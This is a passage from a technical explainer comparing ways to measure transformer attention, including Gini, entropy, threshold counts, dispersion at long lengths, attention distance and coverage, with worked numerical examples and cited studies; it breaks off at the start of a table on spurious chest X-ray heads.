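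The top-1 share uses only the right-hand end, where row A has its one large weight. The top-4 share includes all of row B but leaves out six of row A's small weights, which hold a third of its attention. The Hoyer index squares the weights, so row A's large weight contributes 0.25 to the sum of squares, as much as all of row B, while its nine small weights add only 0.03. Entropy and the Gini coefficient give the small weights more influence, entropy through the logarithm and Gini through rank, so row A is more spread out by both measures.

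These measures don't always agree. The earlier row, with half its weight on one of 1,000 inputs and the rest spread evenly, has an effective number of 63 by entropy, but its Gini coefficient is only 0.50, the same as for an equal split over about 500 inputs. A row that splits its weight equally over 100 of the 1,000 inputs has an effective number of 100 and a Gini coefficient of 0.90. The first row is therefore more concentrated than the second by entropy but less concentrated by Gini. A long tail of tiny weights affects Gini more than entropy because the tail occupies the high ranks.

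The 90 extra inputs don't change the existing weights, so the entropies stay the same. Row B's Gini coefficient rises from 0.6 to 0.96 because the four inputs it attends to are now 4% of those available instead of 40%. In causal models, including masked positions in the calculation therefore gives early queries high Gini coefficients, however evenly they attend to the unmasked tokens.

### Counting weights above a threshold

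A simpler measure is the number of inputs whose attention weight exceeds a threshold. *LaViT* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which trains a small vision-language model to look where a larger one looks, defines an image patch as salient if its weight exceeds 1.5 times the mean. On a test of depth perception, the large model averaged 39.9 salient patches and the untrained small model 53.8. The paper also reports entropies of 4.28 and 4.87, which, if measured in nats, correspond to about 72 and 130 effective patches. Both measures show that the large model is more focused, but the small model has 35% more salient patches and 80% more effective patches.

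The last line of the table above shows one drawback of such a threshold. Adding 90 unused inputs lowers the mean from 0.1 to 0.01, which puts all of row A's small weights above the threshold. Row A's count rises from 1 to 10 and the ranking of the two rows reverses, although the head attends as before.

A threshold can also turn a small change in weights into a large change in the count. If six of ten inputs have a weight of 0.16 and the other four have 0.01, six are above a threshold of 1.5 times the mean. If the six drop to 0.149 and the other four share the difference equally, the count falls to zero, while the effective number from entropy rises only from 7.0 to 8.1. An even row also has a count of zero, so a falling count can mean either narrower or broader attention. Hurley and Rickard call this reliance on the exact threshold "undesirable", and in their table the threshold count meets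 only one criterion, Babies.

The main problem with counting the inputs above a threshold is that the count does not show how much weight they hold. Yang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Sparse Weights*, make this point with rows whose scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. They set a threshold so that the number of weights above it grows only with the logarithm of *n*. For 100,000 inputs, the threshold is 24 times the mean, and about 12 weights exceed it. The row looks extremely sparse by this count, but those 12 inputs hold only about 0.4% of the attention, and reaching 90% takes 61% of the inputs. With a threshold of 1.5 times the mean, about 18% of the inputs count as attended and hold 54% of the weight. The same row therefore has about 12, 18,000 or 61,000 important inputs, depending on the definition.

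### Reasons for choosing Gini or entropy

Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers*, prefer the Gini coefficient to Shannon entropy because it always lies between 0 and 1, which lets them combine it with a second, gradient-based score. This is a weak reason, since normalised entropy has the same range. They also divide each head's coefficient by the layer's total, which would put almost any positive score on a common scale. The crowding of coefficients near 1 matters more. A head with a coefficient of 0.97 would get a weight only 21% larger than a head with 0.80, even though the head with 0.80 spreads its attention over nearly seven times as large a fraction of the entries.

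Acharya and colleagues choose Gini because it measures how unevenly a model distributes attention, but entropy measures this too. Both papers also compute the Gini coefficient over many rows at once instead of row by row, which can change what it measures. Suppose two words of an answer each spread their attention evenly over ten image patches, but one word gives the image 0.9 of its attention and the other gives it 0.1. Each word's row has a Gini coefficient of 0. Pooling the 20 weights gives 0.4, entirely because the two words give the image different amounts of attention.

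The usual argument for dividing entropy by ln *n* is that it makes different inputs comparable. Santiago Toledo and Martínez say that this makes the result interpretable whatever the number of patches. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), a study of a transformer for tabular data, uses this method to compare tables with 4 and 35 blocks of features, whose maximum entropies differ by a factor of about 2.6. However, normalised entropy still changes with *n*. A head that uses half its inputs equally scores 0.50 with 4 inputs and 0.87 with 196, as in the earlier example. Its Gini coefficient is 0.5 in both cases, so Gini is better suited to comparing the fraction of an input that heads use.

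Reporting both entropy and the Gini coefficient is easier to defend. Fu (2025), in *Can an Easy-to-Hard Curriculum Make Reasoning Emerge in Small Language Models?*, reports both, arguing that they respond to different parts of the tail, and the 1,000-input example supports this. Fu expects them to diverge when a head gives up one dominant focus for several secondary ones. That change alone would not make them diverge, because it amounts to a series of Robin Hood transfers, each of which raises entropy and lowers Gini. The tail has to change too. Fu also reads a Gini coefficient near 1 as a sign that one or two tokens dominate, but with 1,000 tokens available, an equal split over 50 of them already gives 0.95.

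Two measures can check each other only if they are computed from the same attention rows. *LoopVL* (2026), which presents a vision-language model that passes its data through the same layers repeatedly, computes entropy for each query in the answer and then averages the results. For Gini, it first averages the attention of all queries, including those in the question, and then computes one coefficient per head from that average. The coefficient rises from 0.405 on the first pass to 0.858 on the second, equivalent to going from attention spread evenly over 60% of the image tokens to attention spread evenly over 14%. Because the averaging comes first, the rise could mean that individual queries narrowed their attention, or that queries that had attended to different parts of the image began attending to the same part.

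## Comparing attention across inputs of different length

Dispersion is the flattening of softmax attention as the number of tokens grows. Each new token adds a positive term to the softmax denominator, which lowers every existing weight, even if the new token is irrelevant to the query. A head can therefore look less focused on a long text than on a short one even when its scores for the shared tokens are the same.

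Suppose one of $n$ inputs has a score 5 higher than the others, which are all tied. That input gets a weight of $e^5/(e^5+n-1)$, where $e^5$ is about 148.

| Inputs | Weight of the leading input | Entropy, nats | Effective number | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 2.51 | 12.3 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 6.40 | 601 | 0.93 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 9.15 | 9,432 | 0.99 |

The leading input always has 148 times the weight of any other, but with 10,000 inputs the others together receive almost all the attention. To keep a weight of 0.60, its score lead would have to rise to 7.3 with 1,000 inputs and 9.6 with 10,000, an increase of about 2.3 (ln 10) each time the number of inputs grows tenfold.

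### Why softmax attention disperses

The same happens with any scores whose spread is limited, as Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024). Let δ be the gap between the largest and smallest scores in a row. The numerator of a weight is at most the exponential of the largest score, and each of the *n* terms in the denominator is at least the exponential of the smallest. The reverse argument gives a lower limit, so

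$$\frac{e^{-\delta}}{n} \le a_j \le \frac{e^{\delta}}{n}.$$

If δ stays below some fixed value as *n* grows, every weight shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. The result for entropy follows in one step. Entropy is the average of −ln *a*, weighted by attention, and the upper limit on the weights makes every −ln *a* at least ln *n* − δ. Therefore

$$\ln n - \delta \le H \le \ln n .$$

If attention entropy stays within a fixed amount δ of its maximum, ln *n*, as the number of inputs *n* grows, then entropy grows like ln *n*, normalised entropy approaches 1, and the effective number of inputs is always at least a fraction $e^{-\delta}$ of those available.

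The scores in a transformer have a limited spread because its vocabulary is finite. The token vectors lie in a bounded region, each layer is a continuous function, and attention only takes weighted averages, so queries and keys stay within bounds however long the text is. Veličković and colleagues conclude that every softmax head that attends to the whole input must eventually disperse, even if it was sharp at the lengths used in training. Heads that attend only to a fixed window are an exception, because the number of tokens they attend to, *n*, stops growing.

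In their main experiment, they trained a small network with one attention head to find the largest item in a set of at most 16 and report a feature of it. On larger sets, the attention weights became more even and accuracy fell, from 98.6% with 16 items to 81.3% with 256, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384. When they lengthened a list of numbers in a prompt to Gemma 2B, an open Google language model, entropy also rose in its first-layer heads. This is weaker evidence of a fault, because entropy would also rise in a head that correctly averages over the whole list.

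The input length at which dispersion matters depends on the spread δ. On a code file of about 4,000 tokens, δ in Gemma 2B averaged 5.7 and ranged from 2.3 to 14.8 across heads. At the average spread, no token out of 4,000 can have a weight above 0.07, but at 14.8 one token could still have half the attention with more than two million others in the input. The theorem describes the limit as inputs grow longer, and some heads may be far from that limit at the lengths people use.

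*From Rigid to Dynamic* reports heads in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B whose entropy stays below 0.00001 nats throughout long inputs. However, it estimates entropy from blocks of tokens, using the extreme values of their queries and keys, and its printed algorithm omits the usual division by $\sqrt{d_k}$. Both could make attention look more concentrated than it is.

### Temperature that grows with length

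Multiplying all the scores in a row by a number β, the inverse temperature, widens the gaps between them. Because the lead an input needs grows with ln *n*, a β proportional to ln *n* should keep attention sharp. Nakanishi (2025) reached this rule by experiment in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, training a language model that learned a separate multiplier for each context size up to 1,024 tokens. The multipliers closely followed a logarithmic curve.

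Scalable-Softmax multiplies the scores by *s* ln *n*, where *n* is the number of inputs and each head learns its own *s*. As *n* grows, the top score's weight approaches 1 if it leads the second by more than 1/*s*, and every weight approaches 0 if all the scores lie within 1/*s* of each other. With *s* = 0.43, an input that scores 5 higher than every other gets a weight of 0.995 among 100 inputs and 0.9996 among 1,000.

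Nakanishi then hid a seven-digit number in a long text. A model trained with Scalable-Softmax could retrieve it from texts about ten times as long as those in training, whereas the ordinary model failed on all but short texts. Part of the gap may come from a position-encoding setting that Nakanishi changed for this test without retraining the models. That change alone harmed the ordinary model even on short texts.

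Sharpening attention helps only if the right input already scores near the top. Veličković and colleagues lowered the temperature of their trained network whenever entropy was high, and accuracy on inputs of 1,024 items rose only from 53.8% to 57.7%.

Researchers also disagree about how fast β should grow with input length *n*. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) analyses tokens that are all equally similar to each other. If β grows too slowly, every token averages over all the rest, and if it grows too fast, each token attends only to itself. The boundary lies at a multiple of $\ln n$. Models with independent, normally distributed scores give $\sqrt{\ln n}$ instead, and YaRN, a popular method for extending a model's context, corresponds to $(\ln n)^2$.

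In *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers*, Bruno, Chen and colleagues (2026) trace the disagreement to how the keys are arranged. Only keys whose scores lie within about 1/β of the highest score receive a comparable share of attention. A longer text puts more keys in that range, while a larger β narrows it. When the two effects balance, attention stays selective without collapsing onto one key. For keys spread evenly over a sphere in *d* dimensions, this requires β to grow as $n^{2/(d-1)}$.

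| Growth of β | Increase from 1,000 to 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| $n^{2/(d-1)}$, *d* = 64 | 1.16 times |
| $\sqrt{\ln n}$ | 1.29 times |
| $\ln n$ | 1.67 times |
| $(\ln n)^2$ | 2.78 times |
| $n^{2/(d-1)}$, *d* = 5 | 10 times |

*A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) derives the competing logarithmic laws from one quantity, the number of scores that lie within a given gap of the maximum. The right law for a trained head therefore has to be measured, and it probably varies within a model. In *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) let each head of a small language model learn its own scaling. The heads learned clearly different curves, and a plain logarithm fitted many of them poorly. *TabICLv2* (2026), a transformer for tabular data, nevertheless uses such scaling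 to counter the same flattening.

### Attention that can be exactly zero

Vasylenko and colleagues' own remedy is to replace softmax with α-entmax,

$$a_j = \big[(\alpha-1)s_j - \tau\big]_+^{1/(\alpha-1)} ,$$

where the brackets turn negative values into 0 and τ is the threshold that makes the weights sum to 1. The function approaches softmax as α approaches 1. A new input whose score falls below the threshold gets no weight and takes none from the others. With α = 1.5, the input that leads by 5 has a weight of exactly 1 among 100, 1,000 or 10,000 inputs.

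Formally, a function disperses completely if $H/\ln n$ approaches 1 for every bounded sequence of scores, as it does for softmax. It is "concentration resilient" if the ratio stays below 1 for at least some bounded sequences. α-entmax meets this second definition, although tied scores still produce perfectly even attention.

*Threshold Differential Attention for Sink-Free, Ultra-Sparse, and Non-Dispersive Language Modeling* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard, under which attention is non-dispersive only if the average of $H_i/\ln i$ approaches 0, where *i* is the query's position. A head that attends equally to $\sqrt{n}$ inputs has a ratio of 0.5, which is low enough for concentration resilience but too high for this standard.

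One attention mechanism discards scores below a threshold that rises with position. In one layer, the average number of surviving keys rose only from 5.1 with 256 tokens to 6.9 with 2,048. A row with *S* surviving keys has an entropy of at most ln *S*, so average entropy could not exceed 1.63 nats at the shorter length or 1.94 at the longer one. If no keys were discarded, the maximum for the last query would rise from 5.55 to 7.62 nats. The proof that the mechanism is non-dispersive assumes that the number of relevant survivors is bounded, and these counts support that assumption between 256 and 2,048 tokens.

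Low dispersion alone doesn't make a model perform well on long inputs. The table gives accuracy figures from Vasylenko and colleagues for two retrieval tasks. One is a synthetic task for models trained on 64-token inputs, and the other asks language models trained on 2,048-token inputs to find a hidden fact.

| Attention | Synthetic, 16,384 tokens | Synthetic, 65,536 tokens | Hidden fact, 16,000 tokens |
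|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 80.2% | 3.0% | 0.8% |
| Scalable-Softmax | 90.6% | 26.7% | 75.2% |
| α-entmax | 66.8% | 9.3% | 1.2% |
| α-entmax with learned temperature | 99.0% | 95.3% | 97.4% |

Plain α-entmax did worse than softmax in the first column and barely better in the third. Scalable-Softmax, which never assigns an exact zero, beat plain α-entmax in all three columns. The best results came from combining exact zeros with a temperature that adapts in each head to the input's length and content.

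*DashAttention* (Huang, Gonçalves et al., 2026) extends the theory to models that first choose blocks of text and then attend within them. Keeping only *k* inputs caps entropy at ln *k*, but such models often average the softmax weights of several heads before choosing, and the average disperses just as each head does. DashAttention uses α-entmax instead of softmax for this step. With 8-billion-parameter models and 16,000 tokens, it scored 83.6% on a set of long-text tasks, against 78.9% and 55.0% for two methods that keep a fixed number of blocks. Full softmax attention scored 85.3% even though it disperses in theory, so dispersion was evidently not the main obstacle for a model already trained on texts of that length.

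### Correcting for the causal mask

The causal mask limits the entropy of the query at position *i* to ln *i*. If every query in a text of 512 tokens spreads its attention perfectly evenly, the average entropy is

$$\frac{1}{512}\sum_{i=1}^{512} \ln i = 5.25 \text{ nats},$$

whereas ln 512 is 6.24. Dividing one by the other gives 0.84 for attention that could not be more even. The error also depends on length: the same calculation gives 0.77 for 64 tokens and 0.89 for 8,192. A plot made this way would show attention spreading out as texts get longer even if it was perfectly even throughout.

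The correct method divides each row by its own maximum before averaging:

$$\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} \frac{H_i}{\ln i} .$$

The sum leaves out the first position, where the ratio is undefined. Perfectly even attention now scores 1 at any length. For the attention matrix for "The dog barked loudly", the correction raises the result from 0.42 to about 0.75. Dividing the sum of the entropies by the sum of their maximum values also works, but it gives later queries more influence.

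Another option is to use a single row. *Sparse Growing Transformer* (2026) measures only the last token's entropy, partly because earlier work found that entropy tends to rise smoothly along a text. Some of that rise is expected because the maximum possible entropy rises too. Using one row removes the averaging problem but makes the result depend on one token, and the maximum still changes with text length.

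Ranking models on texts of the same length requires no correction. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) averages uncorrected entropies over queries but compares models at fixed evaluation lengths. Models trained on longer sequences had lower entropy at every length tested, and the mask cannot explain this difference because it was the same for all the models.

### Choosing a measure for different lengths

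Even after the mask correction, normalised entropy values are not directly comparable across input lengths. Suppose three heads each attend equally to 10 of 1,000 inputs. With 100,000 inputs, the first head still attends equally to 10, the second to 1% of them (1,000), and the third to the cube root of their number (about 46). Only the third head's normalised entropy stays the same.

| | Entropy, nats | Effective number | Normalised entropy | Fraction of inputs, $e^H/n$ |
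|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three heads, 1,000 inputs | 2.30 | 10 | 0.33 | 1% |
| Fixed count, 100,000 inputs | 2.30 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.01% |
| Fixed fraction, 100,000 inputs | 6.91 | 1,000 | 0.60 | 1% |
| Cube root, 100,000 inputs | 3.84 | 46 | 0.33 | 0.05% |

As inputs get longer, each measure stays constant for a different kind of head. The effective number suits tasks that need a fixed number of tokens, such as finding one fact in a long document. The fraction suits questions about how much of a document or image a head uses. Normalised entropy stays constant only if the number of inputs used grows as a power of the input length *n*, and there is little reason to expect this in most tasks. It is useful for testing the formal definitions of dispersion and for putting results at a single length on a scale from 0 to 1. Absolute entropy is enough when the number of inputs is the same.

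Images raise the same problem, because patch size and resolution both change *n*. Cutting 16-pixel patches into 8-pixel ones turns 196 patches into 784. A head that attends evenly to one quarter of the image then covers 196 patches instead of 49. Its entropy rises by ln 4 = 1.39 nats and its normalised entropy rises from 0.74 to 0.79, but the fraction of patches it attends to remains 25%. Enlarging the image while keeping 16-pixel patches has the same effect.

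If attention is uneven inside the old patches, the finer grid also captures concentration that the coarser one missed. A fairer comparison sums the weights of the four small patches inside each large one and then computes entropy on the coarser grid, much as Clark and colleagues summed attention to the pieces of a word. Any remaining difference may still not come from patch size, because models with different patch sizes are usually trained separately.

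For texts, the cleanest comparison keeps the queries the same and changes only how much text comes before them. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) uses the last 16 tokens of each of 100 passages as queries and adds earlier text to lengthen the input from about 8,000 tokens to 64,000. It then subtracts the entropy at the shorter length from the entropy at the longer one. A difference of 0 means that a query uses the same effective number of inputs at both lengths, and a difference of ln 8 = 2.08 nats means that this number has grown eightfold, in proportion to the text.

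*Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (2026) also holds the predicted tokens fixed, but counts how many of the most attended inputs a model must keep for its prediction error to stay within 5%. Making the context eight times longer raised the count by a factor of 4.1 to 6.6, depending on the model and the texts. The factor would be 1 if the model needed a fixed number of inputs, and 8 if it needed a fixed fraction of them. Some of the extra spread on long texts is therefore probably useful to the model.

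## Where attention goes: distance, coverage and ignored inputs

Measures of concentration cannot show where a head attends. Attention distance measures how far the attended inputs are from the query. Incoming attention and coverage show which inputs receive weight and which receive almost none.

### Attention distance in text

For text, attention distance is the average number of tokens between a query and the tokens it attends to, weighted by attention:

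$$D_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,|i-j| .$$

In "The dog barked loudly", the query from "loudly" gives weights of 0.09, 0.24, 0.64 and 0.03 to words that are 3, 2, 1 and 0 tokens away, so its attention distance is 1.39 tokens. Swapping the weights of "The" and "barked" raises the distance to 2.49 but doesn't change the entropy.

Distance and entropy can vary independently, as four invented rows for the 101st token of a text show.

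| | Attention goes to | Distance, tokens | Entropy, nats | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near, few | The previous token | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Near, many | The previous 10 tokens, equally | 5.5 | 2.30 | 10 |
| Far, few | The first token | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| Far, many | The first 10 tokens, equally | 95.5 | 2.30 | 10 |

The average distance doesn't show whether a query splits its attention between near and distant tokens. If the same query gave half its weight to the previous token and half to the first, its average distance would be 50.5, although it attends to nothing in between. Uniform attention over all 101 tokens gives almost the same average, 50. This is a practical problem in models where the first token is an attention sink.

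Some papers therefore sort the weights by distance instead of averaging. *BOSCH* (2026) looks for heads that can work with a short stretch of text and scores each head by the share of its weight that falls within a fixed window of recent tokens. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* sorts the weight into twelve categories, some based on distance, such as the previous token or 17 to 64 tokens back, and others based on role, such as a matching bracket or the start of a sentence.

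The causal mask affects these measures too. A query at position *i* that spreads its attention evenly has an average distance of (*i* − 1)/2, so later queries tend to have longer distances. With a window of 256 tokens, a head that spread its attention evenly over a 1,000-token text would score 0.60 for locality, partly because the first 256 queries have no tokens outside the window to attend to.

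In ordinary language models, early layers mostly attend to nearby tokens, and only a few heads attend far back. *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that replace softmax with a lookup. Each query reads at most one position, so its attention distance can be measured without averaging over weights. In the largest model, most of the 576 heads read mainly from short distances, and 56 never found a match. Long-range heads were more common in later layers.

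### Attention distance in images

Distance between image patches has to be measured on the patch grid, not along the sequence. A vision transformer usually receives its patches row by row, so the last patch of one row and the first patch of the next are neighbours in the sequence but lie on opposite sides of the image. This order is only a convention. Kutscher, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *REOrdering Patches Improves Vision Models*, tried six patch orders with a vision transformer and got about the same accuracy with each.

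Santiago Toledo and Martínez define the distance of a head on a grid of $G \times G = N$ patches as

$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} a_{ij}\,\frac{\lVert p_i-p_j\rVert}{\sqrt{2}\,(G-1)} ,$$

where $p_i$ is the row and column of patch *i*. The denominator is the diagonal of the grid, so the distance lies between 0 and 1. As they do for entropy, they leave out the CLS token, which has no place on the grid. On their 8 × 8 grid, neighbouring patches are 0.10 apart, and perfectly even attention has a distance of 0.42.

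They used this measure to test whether training methods affect how far heads attend. Raghu and colleagues had found that large vision transformers developed local heads in their early layers when trained on about 300 million images, but not when trained on 1.2 million. Santiago Toledo and Martínez instead kept the data fixed and varied three techniques: CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one picture into another and mixes their labels in proportion; AutoAugment, which alters colours and geometry; and label smoothing, which makes the target labels less absolute. They trained a small model, with eight layers of eight heads, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The table gives the shortest distance and the lowest normalised entropy among the 64 heads.

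| CutMix | AutoAugment | Label smoothing | Accuracy | Shortest distance | Lowest entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 48.5% | 0.316 | 0.551 |
| No | No | Yes | 49.2% | 0.315 | 0.635 |
| No | Yes | No | 55.2% | 0.254 | 0.763 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 55.6% | 0.210 | 0.644 |
| Yes | No | No | 55.1% | 0.021 | 0.096 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 55.1% | 0.024 | 0.106 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 60.3% | 0.009 | 0.054 |
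| Yes | Yes | Yes | 63.4% | 0.008 | 0.047 |

The shortest head distance was 0.024 or less in every model trained with CutMix and at least 0.210 in every model trained without it. CutMix and AutoAugment raised accuracy by the same amount when used alone, so the improvement did not depend on having a head with such a short distance. AutoAugment alone lowered the shortest distance from 0.316 to 0.254 but raised the lowest entropy from 0.551 to 0.763, or from about 10 effective patches to 24.

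Santiago Toledo and Martínez suggest that CutMix encourages local attention because the model has to recognise objects from parts of a picture. The most local head fits this explanation poorly because it gathers almost nothing from the area around the query's patch. Its attention distance is 0.008, and any other patch is at least 0.10 away, so at least 92% of its attention to patches stays on the query's own patch. Its entropy also corresponds to only 1.2 effective patches.

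The effect was also much smaller on other data. With all three techniques, the shortest distance fell from 0.317 to 0.199 on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. On Tiny-ImageNet, where a simpler colour change replaced AutoAugment, it fell from 0.301 to 0.244. Each model was trained only once, so the random variation between runs is unknown.

### Incoming attention and coverage

Finding inputs that no query uses requires the columns of the attention matrix. Incoming attention is the mean of an input's column. Coverage is the fraction of inputs that receive more than a chosen level τ from at least one query in at least one head:

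$$c_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_{ij}, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}_\tau = \frac{1}{n}\,\Big|\Big\{\, j : \max_{i,h} a^{(h)}_{ij} > \tau \Big\}\Big| ,$$

where *h* runs over the heads. With softmax, the level has to be above 0.

Suppose a head has four queries and four inputs. Each query could attend only to itself, or all four could attend only to the first input.

| | Each query attends to itself | All attend to the first input |
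|---|---|---|
| Entropy of each row | 0 | 0 |
| Peak weight of each row | 1 | 1 |
| Incoming attention | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Coverage | 4 of 4 inputs | 1 of 4 inputs |

Concentration measures computed row by row give these two heads the same score, because every row has the same weights in a different order, even though one head uses all four inputs and the other ignores three of them. Attention distance is 0 for the head that uses all four inputs and 1.5 for the other, but distance doesn't show how many inputs a head uses. It would also be 1.5 for a head that used all four, if the first and last queries attended to each other's positions and the middle two attended to their own.

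Two inputs can also have the same incoming attention but differ in coverage. If one of 200 queries puts all its weight on an input and the rest put none on it, that input's incoming attention is 0.005. An input that gets 0.005 from every query has the same incoming attention, but only the first input counts as covered at a level of 0.1.

In *REDI*, Im, Diem and Mandl (2026) tested whether incoming attention can identify the patches a vision transformer needs. The model they used, DINOv3, has 201 tokens: 196 patches, the CLS token and four registers, which are extra tokens for global information. They scored each patch by the attention it received in the last layer, averaged over all queries and heads. They kept the top-scoring half of the patches, merged the next quarter into similar patches and condensed the rest into four tokens. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs,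 fell only from 83.5% to 82.6%. Ranking the patches by attention from the CLS token alone gave 82.8%, so including the other 200 queries brought no benefit here.

*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello, 2026) compared incoming attention across 67 models and 850 documents. It multiplied each attention weight by the length of the vector that the head writes from that token, then summed the results over all heads. Because the causal mask favours early tokens, it also subtracted the average for each part of the document. The rank correlation between one model and the consensus of the others averaged 0.87, but only 0.02 when the consensus came from a different document. The tokens that receive attention therefore depend largely on the text, even though the models differ in size, training data and tokenizer.

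Despite this agreement, incoming attention is an imprecise measure of influence. In one small model, Maiorca and colleagues estimated how much a slight change to each token's input vector would alter the model's outputs. The rank correlation between these estimates and incoming attention was 0.635 with the adjustment for vector length and 0.534 without it.

### Averaging over heads and queries

Averaging attention rows before measuring them adds information about how much the rows differ. For *M* heads with rows $p_1, \dots, p_M$ and mean row $\bar p$,

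$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_j p_{mj}\ln\frac{p_{mj}}{\bar p_j} .$$

The last term is the generalised Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is 0 when all the heads have the same row and reaches its maximum, ln *M*, when no two heads attend to the same input. The gap between the two entropies therefore measures how much the heads differ.

Four heads that each spread their attention evenly over a different quarter of an image's 196 patches have an entropy of ln 49 = 3.89 nats each. Their average attention covers the whole image and has an entropy of ln 196 = 5.28 nats. If all four heads attend to the same quarter, the average also has an entropy of 3.89 nats. The exponential of the difference between the average's entropy and the entropy of each head is 4 in the first case and 1 in the second. This number can be read as how many heads with no overlap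 would produce the same difference.

Nozawa and colleagues use this contrast to check whether their training method makes heads specialise. They added a second objective, which ties heads to the area outside a random box, to the one that ties selected heads to the box itself. Across 16 heads in the last layer, the average normalised entropy was 0.8841 for ordinary DINOv2 and 0.7492 with both objectives. The entropy of the averaged heads was 0.9265 for ordinary DINOv2 and 0.9166 with both objectives. The table converts these values to effective numbers for 196 patches.

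| | Different quarters | Same quarter | DINOv2 | DINOv2 with both objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective patches per head | 49 | 49 | 106 | 52 |
| Effective patches, averaged heads | 196 | 49 | 133 | 126 |
| Equivalent number of separate heads | 4 | 1 | 1.3 | 2.4 |

The training halved the effective number of patches per head but only slightly reduced the number for all the heads together. The heads specialised without spreading over more of the image between them. They also still overlap a great deal, as they are equivalent to only 2.4 separate heads out of a possible 16.

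The same identity holds for queries. If each of four queries attends only to itself, each row has an entropy of 0, but the average of the rows is uniform and has an entropy of 1.39 nats. A map averaged over queries therefore doesn't distinguish queries that each attend broadly from queries that attend to different places. Averaging over images creates the same ambiguity, because a head that always attends to the main object may look diffuse if the object's position varies between images.

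*GRIT* (2026), a training method for models that answer questions about images, measures how much a head's attention differs between queries. It first keeps the 50 heads that give the image the most attention, then uses cosine similarity to compare each head's attention map for every generated token with that head's average map. Heads whose maps change most from token to token are the most useful for checking whether a particular word refers to the right part of the image. A head that attends to the same region for every word cannot help with this check, however concentrated its attention is.

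### Different meanings of coverage

Several papers use "coverage" for different quantities. In *LoopVL*, it is the smallest fraction of image tokens that holds 80% of a query's attention to the image. This measures concentration within a row, so it cannot reveal ignored inputs. It equals 25% for both of the four-query heads above.

*Mechanistic Insights into Functional Sparsity in Multimodal LLMs via CoRe Heads* (2026) starts with image tokens known to contain the relevant evidence. For each head, it averages attention over queries and selects the 5% of tokens with the most weight. Coverage is the share of relevant tokens that at least one head in a group selects. This measure detects relevant tokens that every head misses, but it depends on the number of heads in the group. Sixteen heads that each selected 5% of tokens at random would cover an expected 56% of the relevant ones. Only groups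 with the same number of heads can be compared fairly, as in the paper's comparison of its highest- and lowest-ranked heads.

*ACPruner* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses coverage to decide which image tokens a vision-language model should keep. It averages attention over all layers and heads of the image encoder, and defines a patch's coverage as the largest weight the patch receives from any kept token. The method adds tokens one at a time, choosing whichever most increases total coverage, with more important patches counting for more. With 64 of its 576 image tokens, the open model LLaVA-1.5-7B retained 98.2% of its average performance, compared with 96.7% for the best competing method.

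Averaging attention over heads before measuring it can hide a strong connection that only one head makes. In a model with 144 heads, a patch that gets all the weight from one head and none from the others has an average weight of 0.007, close to the 0.005 it would get if every head spread its attention evenly over 196 patches.

### Overlap with a marked region

Other scores measure how much attention falls on an object or a medical finding that people have outlined. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) studies models that change their answers when a question about a chest X-ray is reworded. It compares attention with boxes that radiologists drew around the findings. The main text defines coverage as the share of attention inside the box, but an appendix defines it as the share of the box that lies within the most attended 10% of the image.

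These definitions can give very different results. Suppose a box contains 20 of an image's 200 patches. If five of those patches hold 60% of the attention and the other 15 receive almost none, coverage is 60% by the first definition and 25% by the second. If attention is nearly even but slightly higher inside the box, at 0.0055 per patch against 0.0049 outside, coverage is 11% by the first and 100% by the second.

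In a sample of 200, coverage averaged 8.4% when the answer changed and 14.2% when it stayed the same. Larger boxes tend to contain a larger share of attention, so if these figures use the first definition, the gap could be partly due to smaller findings in the questions with unstable answers. The second definition avoids this problem by dividing by the area of the box. Sadanandan and Behzadan themselves call overlap an imperfect proxy for whether a model uses the image.

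For photographs, Nozawa and colleagues average the CLS rows of the last layer's heads, keep the patches above the mean and compare the resulting mask with the object's outline. The score is the area shared by the mask and the object, divided by the area that either one covers. Their training raised a large model's score from 63.7% to 67.3%. A smaller model with ordinary DINOv2 training scored higher, at 68.3%, even though the large model was better at labelling the parts of an image once the researchers trained a classifier on its patch vectors. A high overlap score is therefore not evidence that a model represents objects better.

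The threshold for discarding small attention weights also affects the result. *Inhibited Self-Attention* (2026) measures the ratio of attention on the object to attention on the background at increasing thresholds, each set as a percentage of the peak weight. In a standard vision transformer, the ratio was highest at intermediate thresholds and fell at the highest ones, because many of the most attended patches were in the background.

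### Heads fixed on the corner of a chest X-ray

Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, found a head that often attends to text printed in the corner of chest X-rays instead of to the lungs. They examined the CLS rows of all 144 heads in a model pretrained on ordinary photographs. Three heads had an entropy below 3 nats.

| Head | Entropy, nats | Effective patches | Peak weight | Distance |
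|---|---|---|---|---|
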